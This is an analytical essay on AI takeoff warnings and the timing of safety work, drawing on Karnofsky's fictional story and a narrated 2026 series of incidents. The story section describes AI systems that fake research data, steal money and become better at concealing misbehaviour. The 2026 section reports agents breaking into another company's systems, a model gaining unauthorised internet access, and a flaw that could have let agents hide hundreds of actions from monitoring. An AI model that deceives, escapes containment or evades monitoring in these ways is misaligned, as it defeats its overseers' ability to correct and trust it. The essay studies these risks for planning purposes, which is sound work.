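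Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will interrupt it. People also confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning of what will happen if nobody acts. A flat prediction of disaster may alarm people more than a conditional warning, because everyone knows that somebody will act. If the prediction alarms people enough, they will prevent the disaster and it won't come true. He adds that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves in the same way.

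Readers answered with cases in which people did sleepwalk. The crisis before the First World War lasted more than a month, and diplomats still failed to prevent the war. Another reader doubted that the Cold War belonged among the successes, because the Soviet Union collapsed unexpectedly after several narrow escapes. Schubert claims only that people overestimate sleepwalking on average. Measuring how strong that bias is would require a representative sample of past warnings, which nobody in the discussion had.

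His list of the conditions that make it likelier is more useful here. People are more likely to sleepwalk if:

- the disaster comes too fast
- they can't easily observe it
- voters have more immediate concerns
- somebody has to overcome a conflict or *free riding*, which means leaving others to pay for a benefit that everyone shares
- the problem turns out to be technically harder than they thought

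A slow multipolar takeoff removes the problem of speed. But it makes free riding worse, because no power is strong enough to deal with the danger alone, and each can hope that the others will hold back. It also does nothing about faults that people can't observe.

### Repairs that hide the cause

Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* tells a story in which people notice nearly every warning and lose control anyway. Early customer-service systems give false information and offend customers. Companies train them not to, complaints become rarer, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

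Later, research systems fake their data to make new algorithms look better, and other systems steal money when told to make it. The companies respond as they did before, and these incidents also become rarer, but nobody knows why. The training may have made the systems more honest, or better at deceiving people, or better at judging when somebody would catch them. Karnofsky compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while many of his competitors failed drug tests.

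A fall in incidents is not evidence for one of these explanations over another if all of them predict it. If people initially think a system is equally likely to be honest or merely careful, and incidents would become rarer either way, the odds are still even after the fall. Now suppose inspectors can catch 40% of the careful systems and never accuse an honest one. If they find nothing, the chance that the system is honest rises to about 63%, which is hardly enough to justify giving it control of an army.

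In the story, two employees argue about whether to go on. One points to a chart of falling incidents. The other replies that researchers spent a week studying a system that had stolen money and still couldn't explain why it did so. The first answers that if they stop, a less careful company will carry on, and if the government stops everyone, other countries will catch up. The first adds that even improving security would take too much time. Eventually a group of AI systems robs a bank together, and many people call for an immediate halt. Others call the robbery an anomaly, and by the time anyone has worked out what happened, better systems are already in use.

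Karnofsky wrote the story to make the danger easier to picture, and he admits that the argument for it is far from conclusive. The story is convincing mainly because nobody in it has to be especially stupid. Each repair works as far as anyone can tell, and each refusal to stop makes sense to the person refusing. But he assumes that people have prepared little beforehand. A warning period of ten years or more would give researchers longer to develop ways of looking inside an AI system, which the worried employee needed to win the argument.

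### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models also misbehaved in several cybersecurity incidents that year. OpenAI then carried out a wider review of its models' activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

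The first response was informal. On 19 August Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote that the leading companies seemed almost to have stopped racing. He compared this to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, except that the companies had no formal agreement. White House plans to vet the most advanced models before wide release might have a similar effect. So might an industry body to test them, which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested in a proposal that other AI leaders endorsed.

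In September Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Some commentators distrusted his motives, and the headline of EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat". In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), critics said a slowdown could strengthen the largest companies just as many others were trying to catch up. But the others could catch up more easily if only the leaders slowed down. The objection is stronger against rules that slow every company and keep them in their current order.

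Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet without permission. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It tightened security, cut off internet access, and had teams of AI agents try to break out so it could fix the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted a month at most.

Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published the results of their pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that neither organisation had checked the fixes.

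On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety for the next generation than it could yet meet, and would wait longer if still dissatisfied in January. It had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

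A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose control of their own future, and that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

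### What the companies gave up

These events are good evidence that AI companies notice warnings. Anthropic acted before an incident forced it to, unlike most of the students in the smoke-filled room when others were present. OpenAI published its own proposal within hours, which probably fits Grace's point that it is easier to express concern after somebody else has.

There is less evidence of agreement about the cause. Anthropic found no single root cause for its models' misbehaviour. It has repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. OpenAI's changes in September also dealt mostly with what agents can access and who monitors them. These measures are sensible, but containing an agent doesn't explain why it tried to escape. If the number of escapes now falls, the companies will face the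 question that the employees in Karnofsky's story argued about. They have an advantage over those employees, because outside reviewers have started to look for faults and publish what they find.

The evidence that companies will put themselves at a disadvantage to their rivals is weaker still. If effective compute doubles every four months, as in the last section, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would see a rival that carried on gain about 27% on it. A company that spent three years on tests, the high alignment tax that Byrnes feared, would fall behind by a factor of 512. The pauses of 2026 show that companies can accept the smaller loss, though Anthropic accepted only part of it because its smaller projects continued.

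Anthropic may even have gained financially. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of that, about $2.4 billion, went on serving paying customers. The rest went on training, research and free users, among other things. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (Világgazdaság, 2026), a survey of the industry for investors, suggests that a slowdown could improve the company's efficiency and need not worry its shareholders. Lenders have also become more careful about AI companies that depend on outside money. Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for only eleven days when Amodei's essay appeared.

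A pause that saves a company money can still make people safer, but we learn little from it about whether the company would pause if it had to lose money. Similarly, in Grace's example, people who leave a building for free beer on the lawn are safe from the fire, but they might not have left if they had to give something up. A company that stops for six weeks when its investors don't mind might refuse to stop for a year when a rival is about to overtake it.

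Amodei doesn't expect voluntary measures to be enough. He thinks only a law can make everyone comply, and has proposed one for the US. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent experts would also work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

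Such a law would largely remove the problem of rivals within America, but not the problem of China. The executives asking for limits therefore depend on a president who has rejected calls to slow down, and on China accepting similar limits. So far, companies have acted on warnings when this required little sacrifice, and nobody has yet tested whether they or their governments would make large sacrifices.

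### Ozone and climate

Governments have had long warnings before. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland reported that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.5 to 4.5°C. At first, governments responded to the two warnings at a similar pace.

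| Step | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish a clear warning | 1974 | 1979 |
| Governments sign a general treaty that requires no specific cuts | 1985 | 1992 |
| Governments agree on required cuts | 1987 | 1997, for richer countries only |
| Years from the warning to required cuts | 13 | 18 |

Rich countries had stopped making nearly all CFCs by 1996, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But the United States never ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and the 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target. The world now emits over 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990.

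Neither case had a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. The nearest thing Grace could find for ozone was a 1976 report in which the US academy concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory. Several countries then banned some uses of CFCs. She compares this to one person smelling smoke, going to look, and coming back to tell a few friends. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which was much easier to understand than a theory about chlorine. Governments signed the 1987 treaty before scientists had conclusively shown that CFCs caused the hole.

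Governments that agreed to limit CFCs still had to deal with the cost. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and substitutes were within reach. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so a country couldn't expect to profit by refusing to join. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and later received money to help them. The American government also expected the benefits to its own citizens' health to exceed the cost.

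Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and a country that cut its use alone would pay the whole cost for a small part of the benefit. Suppose a cut costs a country $1 billion and saves the world $5 billion. If the country receives a tenth of the savings, it loses $500 million by acting alone, although the world gains $4 billion overall. Schubert lists climate change twice, once because it doesn't seem urgent enough to voters and once because of free riding.

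The measures AI companies took in 2026 are closer to the ozone case. A company that stops its agents from breaking into other people's computers avoids lawsuits and bad publicity, and one that protects its models from thieves keeps its most valuable property. Delaying superintelligence for a long time is more like cutting carbon emissions, because a company or country that delays gets little protection if others go ahead. Because few companies make advanced AI chips, a group of countries could still borrow from the ozone treaty and refuse to sell the chips to anyone outside an agreement such as the one in *AI 2040*. But nobody has a substitute for more capable AI the way chemists did for CFCs, and giving it up will get harder every year as businesses and armies come to depend on it.

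Even the pace of the ozone treaty might be too slow. The treaty came 13 years after the first scientific paper and 11 years after the academy's report, and rich countries took another nine years to stop making CFCs. In the invented history, recognition comes in 2030 and the point of no return is in 2042. At the ozone treaty's pace, an agreement on AI would come between 2041 and 2043.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. In early 2020, many of them closed schools and borders within about three months of the first reports of Covid. But people were already dying, and Grace notes that the public never came close to agreeing on how much caution was right. If the dangerous faults in AI stay hidden until late, governments can't count on a visible emergency to speed them up. They would have to negotiate the rules and build the means of inspection earlier, while most people still think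 there is no danger.

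## Which work gains and loses value

A decade of warning makes slow projects more valuable because they have time to produce results. It also reduces the value of work that companies and governments will eventually do without being urged. This matters when officials who negotiate rules and engineers who build inspection equipment choose their work, since they could spend the same years on something else.

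### Reasons to wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considers how the value of an hour's work on reducing existential risk depends on when somebody does it. Existential risks are dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

His reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. That person would have achieved more by working later, when they knew more, even if they made no mistake at the time.

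In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a slow takeoff would make most earlier preparations obsolete "as better solutions would gradually become visible". Brian Tomasik quotes this remark in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). Bostrom means preparations made before the takeoff begins, so in the invented history his remark would apply to preparations made before or during the first half of the warning period.

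Tomasik thinks some early work would last. Mathematicians worked out decades ago how many steps certain computing problems require, and later discoveries won't change the answer. Early ideas can also shape how people respond long afterwards, though misleading ideas can last as long as good ones. The *Terminator* films, for example, still influence news reports about AI.

Another reason to wait, given in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), is that AI may make research very cheap. The paper estimates that if current trends last until AI does as much research as people do, AI's research effort will then be growing at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human effort. The price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 had already fallen 500-fold in less than three years. Paying people to do a task now is a waste if AI will soon be able to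 do it just as well.

### What has to start early

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think people can leave everything to later AI. Some dangers will arrive before anyone has a superintelligent system they can trust. Some solutions, such as an agreement to share power after advanced AI arrives, also work only if people adopt them beforehand. Rivals have a reason to sign such an agreement while they don't know which of them will win, but a winner has much less reason to sign.

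They also think human institutions are too slow to prepare at the last moment. AI might compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years while people kept thinking and meeting at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

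A slow takeoff wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem. The takeoff in the invented history lasts eleven years, long enough for a century of progress at the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They therefore want governments to start now to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use AI, and design laws for new subjects such as the rights of digital minds. They would also start building and testing AI tools that help people make decisions together, so that these are widely used by the time the fastest changes begin.

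Ord has four more general reasons for starting early:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether an effort is going in the right direction. If a movement trains specialists when it needs generalists, it trains more of the wrong people each year until somebody notices.
- *Self-improvement* includes education, political influence and better management, which help in every later year.
- *Growth* means using work now to obtain more work later, by investing money or recruiting people.
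- *Serial depth* matters when each stage of a project has to wait for the one before, as each storey of a skyscraper does. Extra workers can't then make up for a late start.

Ord is least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most. He is more confident about growth, and thinks an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. But growth slows once the people easiest to interest have joined, and very fast growth can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

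Ord roughly estimates that research on a specific danger could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much now as later. If both guesses are right, a year of early recruiting achieves as much as a hundred years of early research. He makes an exception for research that shows whether a danger is real, persuades academics to take it seriously or keeps supporters interested.

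He planned for more time than the scenario provides. A survey at the time gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. In that time, people could first build a movement, then gather money and influence, and leave most specialist research until last. Twelve years of warning, split evenly, would leave only four years for each stage. A movement that grows by 20% a year doubles in four years but grows sixfold in ten, so people who begin before recognition can recruit far more people than those who wait for it.

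### Seven kinds of work

The table applies these arguments to a decade of warning. Its entries are judgements, and nobody has measured the differences.

| Kind of work | Best time | Value compared with a warning of a year or two |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical alignment | Before recognition, or soon after | Higher, if the theory applies to later AI designs |
| Work on current models | Throughout, on each new generation | Lower for early repairs, which companies will often make anyway |
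| Verification technology | Before governments want an agreement | Higher, because factories have time to produce it |
| Law and treaties | General powers early, technical limits later | Higher, because slow negotiations can finish |
| Training people | First half of the warning period | Much higher |
| Safety ties with China | From the start | Higher, because China has more time to catch up |
| Saved money | Once AI can do much of the research | Higher, if the owner spends it in time |

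Theoretical alignment research benefits most if the work has to happen in a fixed order. In one earlier example, researchers had to begin eight years before recognition. But an explanation of one kind of neural network might no longer apply if the design changes. A proof about every system that learns from data would still apply, though it would probably reveal less about the systems companies build.

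Bostrom's objection applies most to work on current models. Shlegeris expected companies to do much of this work themselves in a slow takeoff, and a repair to a 2026 model may be irrelevant by 2036. The researchers who made the repair will still have learned something, as will anyone who wants to know which dangers are real, and what they learn could be more valuable than the repair.

Verification technology is worth building before anyone needs it. Nobody knows when an accident or a change of government will make leaders willing to sign an agreement, and they may not stay willing for the year or two that engineers need to get the first equipment ready. A prototype built five years early costs its developers some money and may have to be adapted to newer chips, but without one, leaders may lose their chance to reach an agreement.

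Lawmakers face the same uncertainty about dates, and are also unsure what to restrict. They can decide early who may inspect a data centre and who may order a halt. But a limit on computing power written today would probably be out of date within a few years, because training keeps getting more efficient. A decade of warning also gives lawmakers more than one political opportunity, since it includes at least two American presidential elections. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that anyone who considers the Trump administration unusually unlikely to regulate AI has a reason to plan for later years.

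Whether training people is worthwhile depends on how much time is left. Suppose an experienced researcher stops her work for four years to train two others, who then become as productive as she is. With twelve years left, the three of them do 24 years of research between them, compared with 12 if she had kept working alone. With five years left, they do three years of research instead of five. On these assumptions, she should teach if she has more than six years left and do research if she has less. In the invented history, however, nobody knows that the point of no return will come in 2042, so she can't tell how many years she has left.

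Safety ties with China take a long time to develop because researchers and officials have to learn whom they can trust. MacAskill and Taylor think China's attitude to safety is more likely to matter if advanced AI arrives later. If countries were equally capable, that attitude would matter throughout the takeoff, because a careful country gains little from its caution if an equally capable one is careless. Delaney would also give more weight to the domestic policy of China and middle-sized powers on medium and long timelines.

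Hanson's advice to save money works only if savers can still spend it usefully later. If savings earn 5% a year but there is a 10% chance each year that the point of no return comes first, their expected usefulness falls by about 5.5% a year. If AI also doubles the amount of research a dollar buys each year, it rises by 89% a year. Cheap AI labour is therefore a much better reason to save than interest is. But much of this money is invested in AI companies, whose shares could collapse in a slowdown. Savers may also wait too long, because buying AI labour a year later is always likely to seem better than buying it now.

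### The case for planning for a fast takeoff instead

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) compared fast and slow takeoffs in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, and Tomasik credits them with the argument that it may be better to concentrate on a fast takeoff even if a slow one is more likely. People would have the least warning of a fast takeoff and the fewest people would be working on the problem, so each person's work would make more difference than in a slow takeoff, when almost everyone would eventually join in.

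In a related argument, Bostrom argued that individuals can have more influence if governments notice the importance of AI late, so he suggested that activists might plan mostly for that case even if they considered it less likely. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that because nobody knows when a danger will arrive, people should prefer to work on those that might come early, other things being equal.

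Tomasik calls the argument for focusing on fast takeoffs reasonable, but he thinks they may be so unlikely that the extra influence from working on them doesn't make up for it. Early work may also have unusual influence over how society approaches a slow takeoff. He thinks people who study the most likely future learn more that is useful for other purposes, such as international relations, and may discover that they have misunderstood the problem. He thinks a medieval philosopher who asked whether God existed would have achieved more than one who calculated which act of worship would please God most. Tomasik suggests concentrating on takeoffs that last a few years.

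His doubt about probability has less force now than it had in 2014. The last estimates in the section on likelihood put the chance of a decade of warning at 14.5% or 33.5%. At 14.5%, a project that helps only if there is a decade of warning must do about six times as much good in that case to match a project that helps only if there is less. At 33.5%, it must do about twice as much. A long-term recruiting project might do that much more good, but a slightly better repair to current models would not.

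The effect of effort also depends on how dangerous each case is. If a group's work doubles the odds of avoiding an AI takeover, a 50% chance of avoiding one rises to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points. A 5% chance rises by less than 5 points and a 95% chance by about 2, so the work achieves most when the outcome is uncertain.

On Greenblatt's estimates, humanity has a 93% chance of avoiding takeover under a well-supported ten-year agreement and a 25% chance if hardly anyone makes an effort. Doubling the odds of avoiding takeover adds about 3 percentage points in the first case and 15 in the second, which favours preparing for the second. Delaney points out that someone who considers catastrophe very likely might reach the opposite conclusion, because if humanity has almost no chance when AI arrives quickly, people should work on the cases in which it arrives slowly enough for humanity to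 survive. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore disagree about which timeline to plan for, even if they agree on every forecast.

### MacAskill and Taylor's estimates

In their January 2026 research note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor write that work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI research and development becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Work to improve a future in which no takeover happens probably has the most leverage if full automation takes more than 10 years.

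Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good. MacAskill and Taylor therefore each estimated the chances of avoiding several other failures for each of three dates. A few people might seize power, or a war or pandemic might cause lasting damage. The people left in control might have poor values, or fail to reason well about them and reach agreement with others. Each author then multiplied these estimates together.

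| Full automation by the end of | Value of a future without takeover (Taylor) | Value of a future without takeover (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A value of 1 would mean a near-best future was certain. MacAskill's figures are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks people with good enough values are much less likely to hold power. Their ratios between the dates are more alike. Taylor considers the 2035 future 29% more valuable than the 2027 one and 93% more valuable than the 2045 one. For MacAskill, the differences are 54% and 58%. The 2027 future is less valuable mainly because a small group is more likely to seize power, and the 2045 future mainly because authoritarian governments are more likely to control the future.

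Taylor's figure for 2045 appears to contain an error. Her four probabilities for that date are 75, 95, 55 and 40%, which multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14. With that correction, the 2035 future is about 75% more valuable than the 2045 one, so the order stays the same.

By these ratios, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point on the 2035 timeline does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once might reduce risk by that much more on the 2027 timeline, because few others would have time to help. They therefore advise these people to concentrate on the shorter end of the 2-to-10-year range.

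Donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027 because there is so little time to train people and start organisations. With more time, they could expand projects gradually and perhaps hire millions of AI researchers. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of this money, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continued from 2026 to 2035, its resources would grow 2.4- to 7.5-fold. MacAskill and Taylor advise donors to plan for dates closer to 2035.

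Improving the future is a different task, because the work is wasted if AI takes over. They expect takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on preventing it and the takeoff will probably be slower. They can't tell whether improving the future will also be easier by then. People will understand the problems better, but those who now have friends and former colleagues in the leading AI companies may have little influence over a government project or a Chinese one. They therefore prefer dates around 2045 mostly because the chance of survival is better.

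These are rough judgements about timelines, whereas the length of a warning period also depends on when people recognise what is coming. But MacAskill and Taylor expect later takeoffs to be slower, so their reasons for working on the quality of the future probably also apply to a decade of warning. If many people take up alignment work during that decade, the dangers from competition and concentrated power may also become more neglected than alignment.

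### Weighing the years by importance

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) suggests combining probability and leverage by asking when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI will reach a certain ability. Some of these decisions, such as what to do with transformative AI, may come well after it arrives.

*Timelines to what?* takes the importance of each period from figures that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation, then multiplies each figure by an estimate of how much one person's work can achieve in that period. The multipliers are 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one third after 2036. The weighted figures are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing each by that total gives the shares in the fourth column. The last column uses milder multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and one half.

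| Period | Importance of decisions | Multiplier | Share after weighting | Share with milder multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | 32% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 26% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | 21% |

If work achieved the same amount in every period, the shares would be those in the second column, and the years after 2036 would matter most. tlevin's multipliers alone make those years matter least, since the forecast is unchanged. tlevin adapted the multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and says they may be totally wrong.

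He applies the method to a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes a person 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036. If a person's influence on each period depends on the work they do in it, someone who skips the degree scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 before weighting. Someone who takes it misses the first period and scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is slightly better. With tlevin's weights, skipping the degree scores higher, 87 to 60. Skipping is better whenever work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work between 2029 and 2036.

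tlevin published this in June 2026, five months before METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. If the decisions before 2029 now deserve 30% of the importance instead of 15%, and the other periods shrink in proportion, the first period's weighted share rises from 44 to 65%. The share for the years after 2036 falls to 8%. That share isn't the chance of a decade of warning, however, because important decisions could remain after 2036 even if AI arrived suddenly in 2028.

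### Whether work for one case helps in the other

In 2026, Ord returned to these questions and recommended planning for *broad timelines*, a wide range of possible dates rather than a single year. He defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate was 2038, with an 80% chance that it would arrive between 3 and 100 years from 2026.

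He thought governments should do more to prepare for an early date, but that people already working on AI risk might be neglecting later ones. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He saw a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value. More generally, he guessed that if somebody's best option took five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time after they had allowed for AI timelines. He gave the example of Giving What We Can, an organisation he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity. More than 10,000 people had joined in seventeen years, and he estimated that it had done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

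He also warned that plans made for today's world may not suit the one in which AI arrives. By 2035, the leading companies and the main AI techniques could be different, China might have its own strong chip industry, and high unemployment might have changed what voters would accept. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the people now in power, and make fewer claims that would discredit the field if nothing dramatic happened for ten years.

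Greenblatt agreed with much of this but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thought people find it easier to work on a danger when it is close and they know which companies and techniques are involved. Above all, he expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI took longer, but work aimed at long timelines to help much less if AI came soon.

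People can usually switch from short-term plans to long-term ones more easily than the reverse. Inspection equipment built in a hurry for 2028 could still serve a treaty in 2035, and researchers who study current models could move on to later ones, but a student who is still in training when AI takes over will not have helped at all. Some long-term work has to start early, though. Delaney agrees with the general rule but makes an exception for building a community, because nobody can compress years of growth into the last few months.

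Invented figures suggest how much this disagreement matters. Suppose a project designed for a short timeline achieves 10 units of good if the timeline is short and 5 if people get a decade of warning. Another project, designed for a decade of warning, achieves 1 unit if the timeline is short and 12 if the decade comes. The second project is better only if the decade is more than 56% likely. If the first project achieved just 1 unit in the long case, that threshold would still be 45%. So on these figures, someone who accepts a 33.5% chance of a decade should choose the short-term project even if Greenblatt is wrong about how well short-term work transfers. Ord would have to argue that some long-term projects achieve far more than 12 units. At those odds, the second project would need to achieve about 23 to match a first project that achieves 5 in the long case.

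One reader, replying to Greenblatt, thought that believing in short timelines could itself do harm, because Anthropic and others justify building more powerful AI by saying that it is coming soon anyway and that they will do it more responsibly. Another reader, replying to Ord, doubted that people working on AI risk were preparing well for short timelines. This reader complained that research on problems other than alignment often assumes there will be plenty of time and doesn't explain how to solve them if there isn't. The reader wanted more effort put into gaining time, perhaps by pausing AI development.

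Greenblatt thought the best objection to his own view was that much of the work should aim to improve the future rather than prevent takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He didn't accept either claim, but he was very uncertain about both.

Even if these disagreements can't be settled, people needn't all plan for the same date. Delaney leans towards planning for a date with a 30% chance that AI arrives sooner. But he thinks staff at the leading AI companies and in important government posts should plan for much earlier dates, and high-school students for later ones. This applies even if they all agree about when AI is likely to arrive, because a company employee can act this year and a student usually can't.
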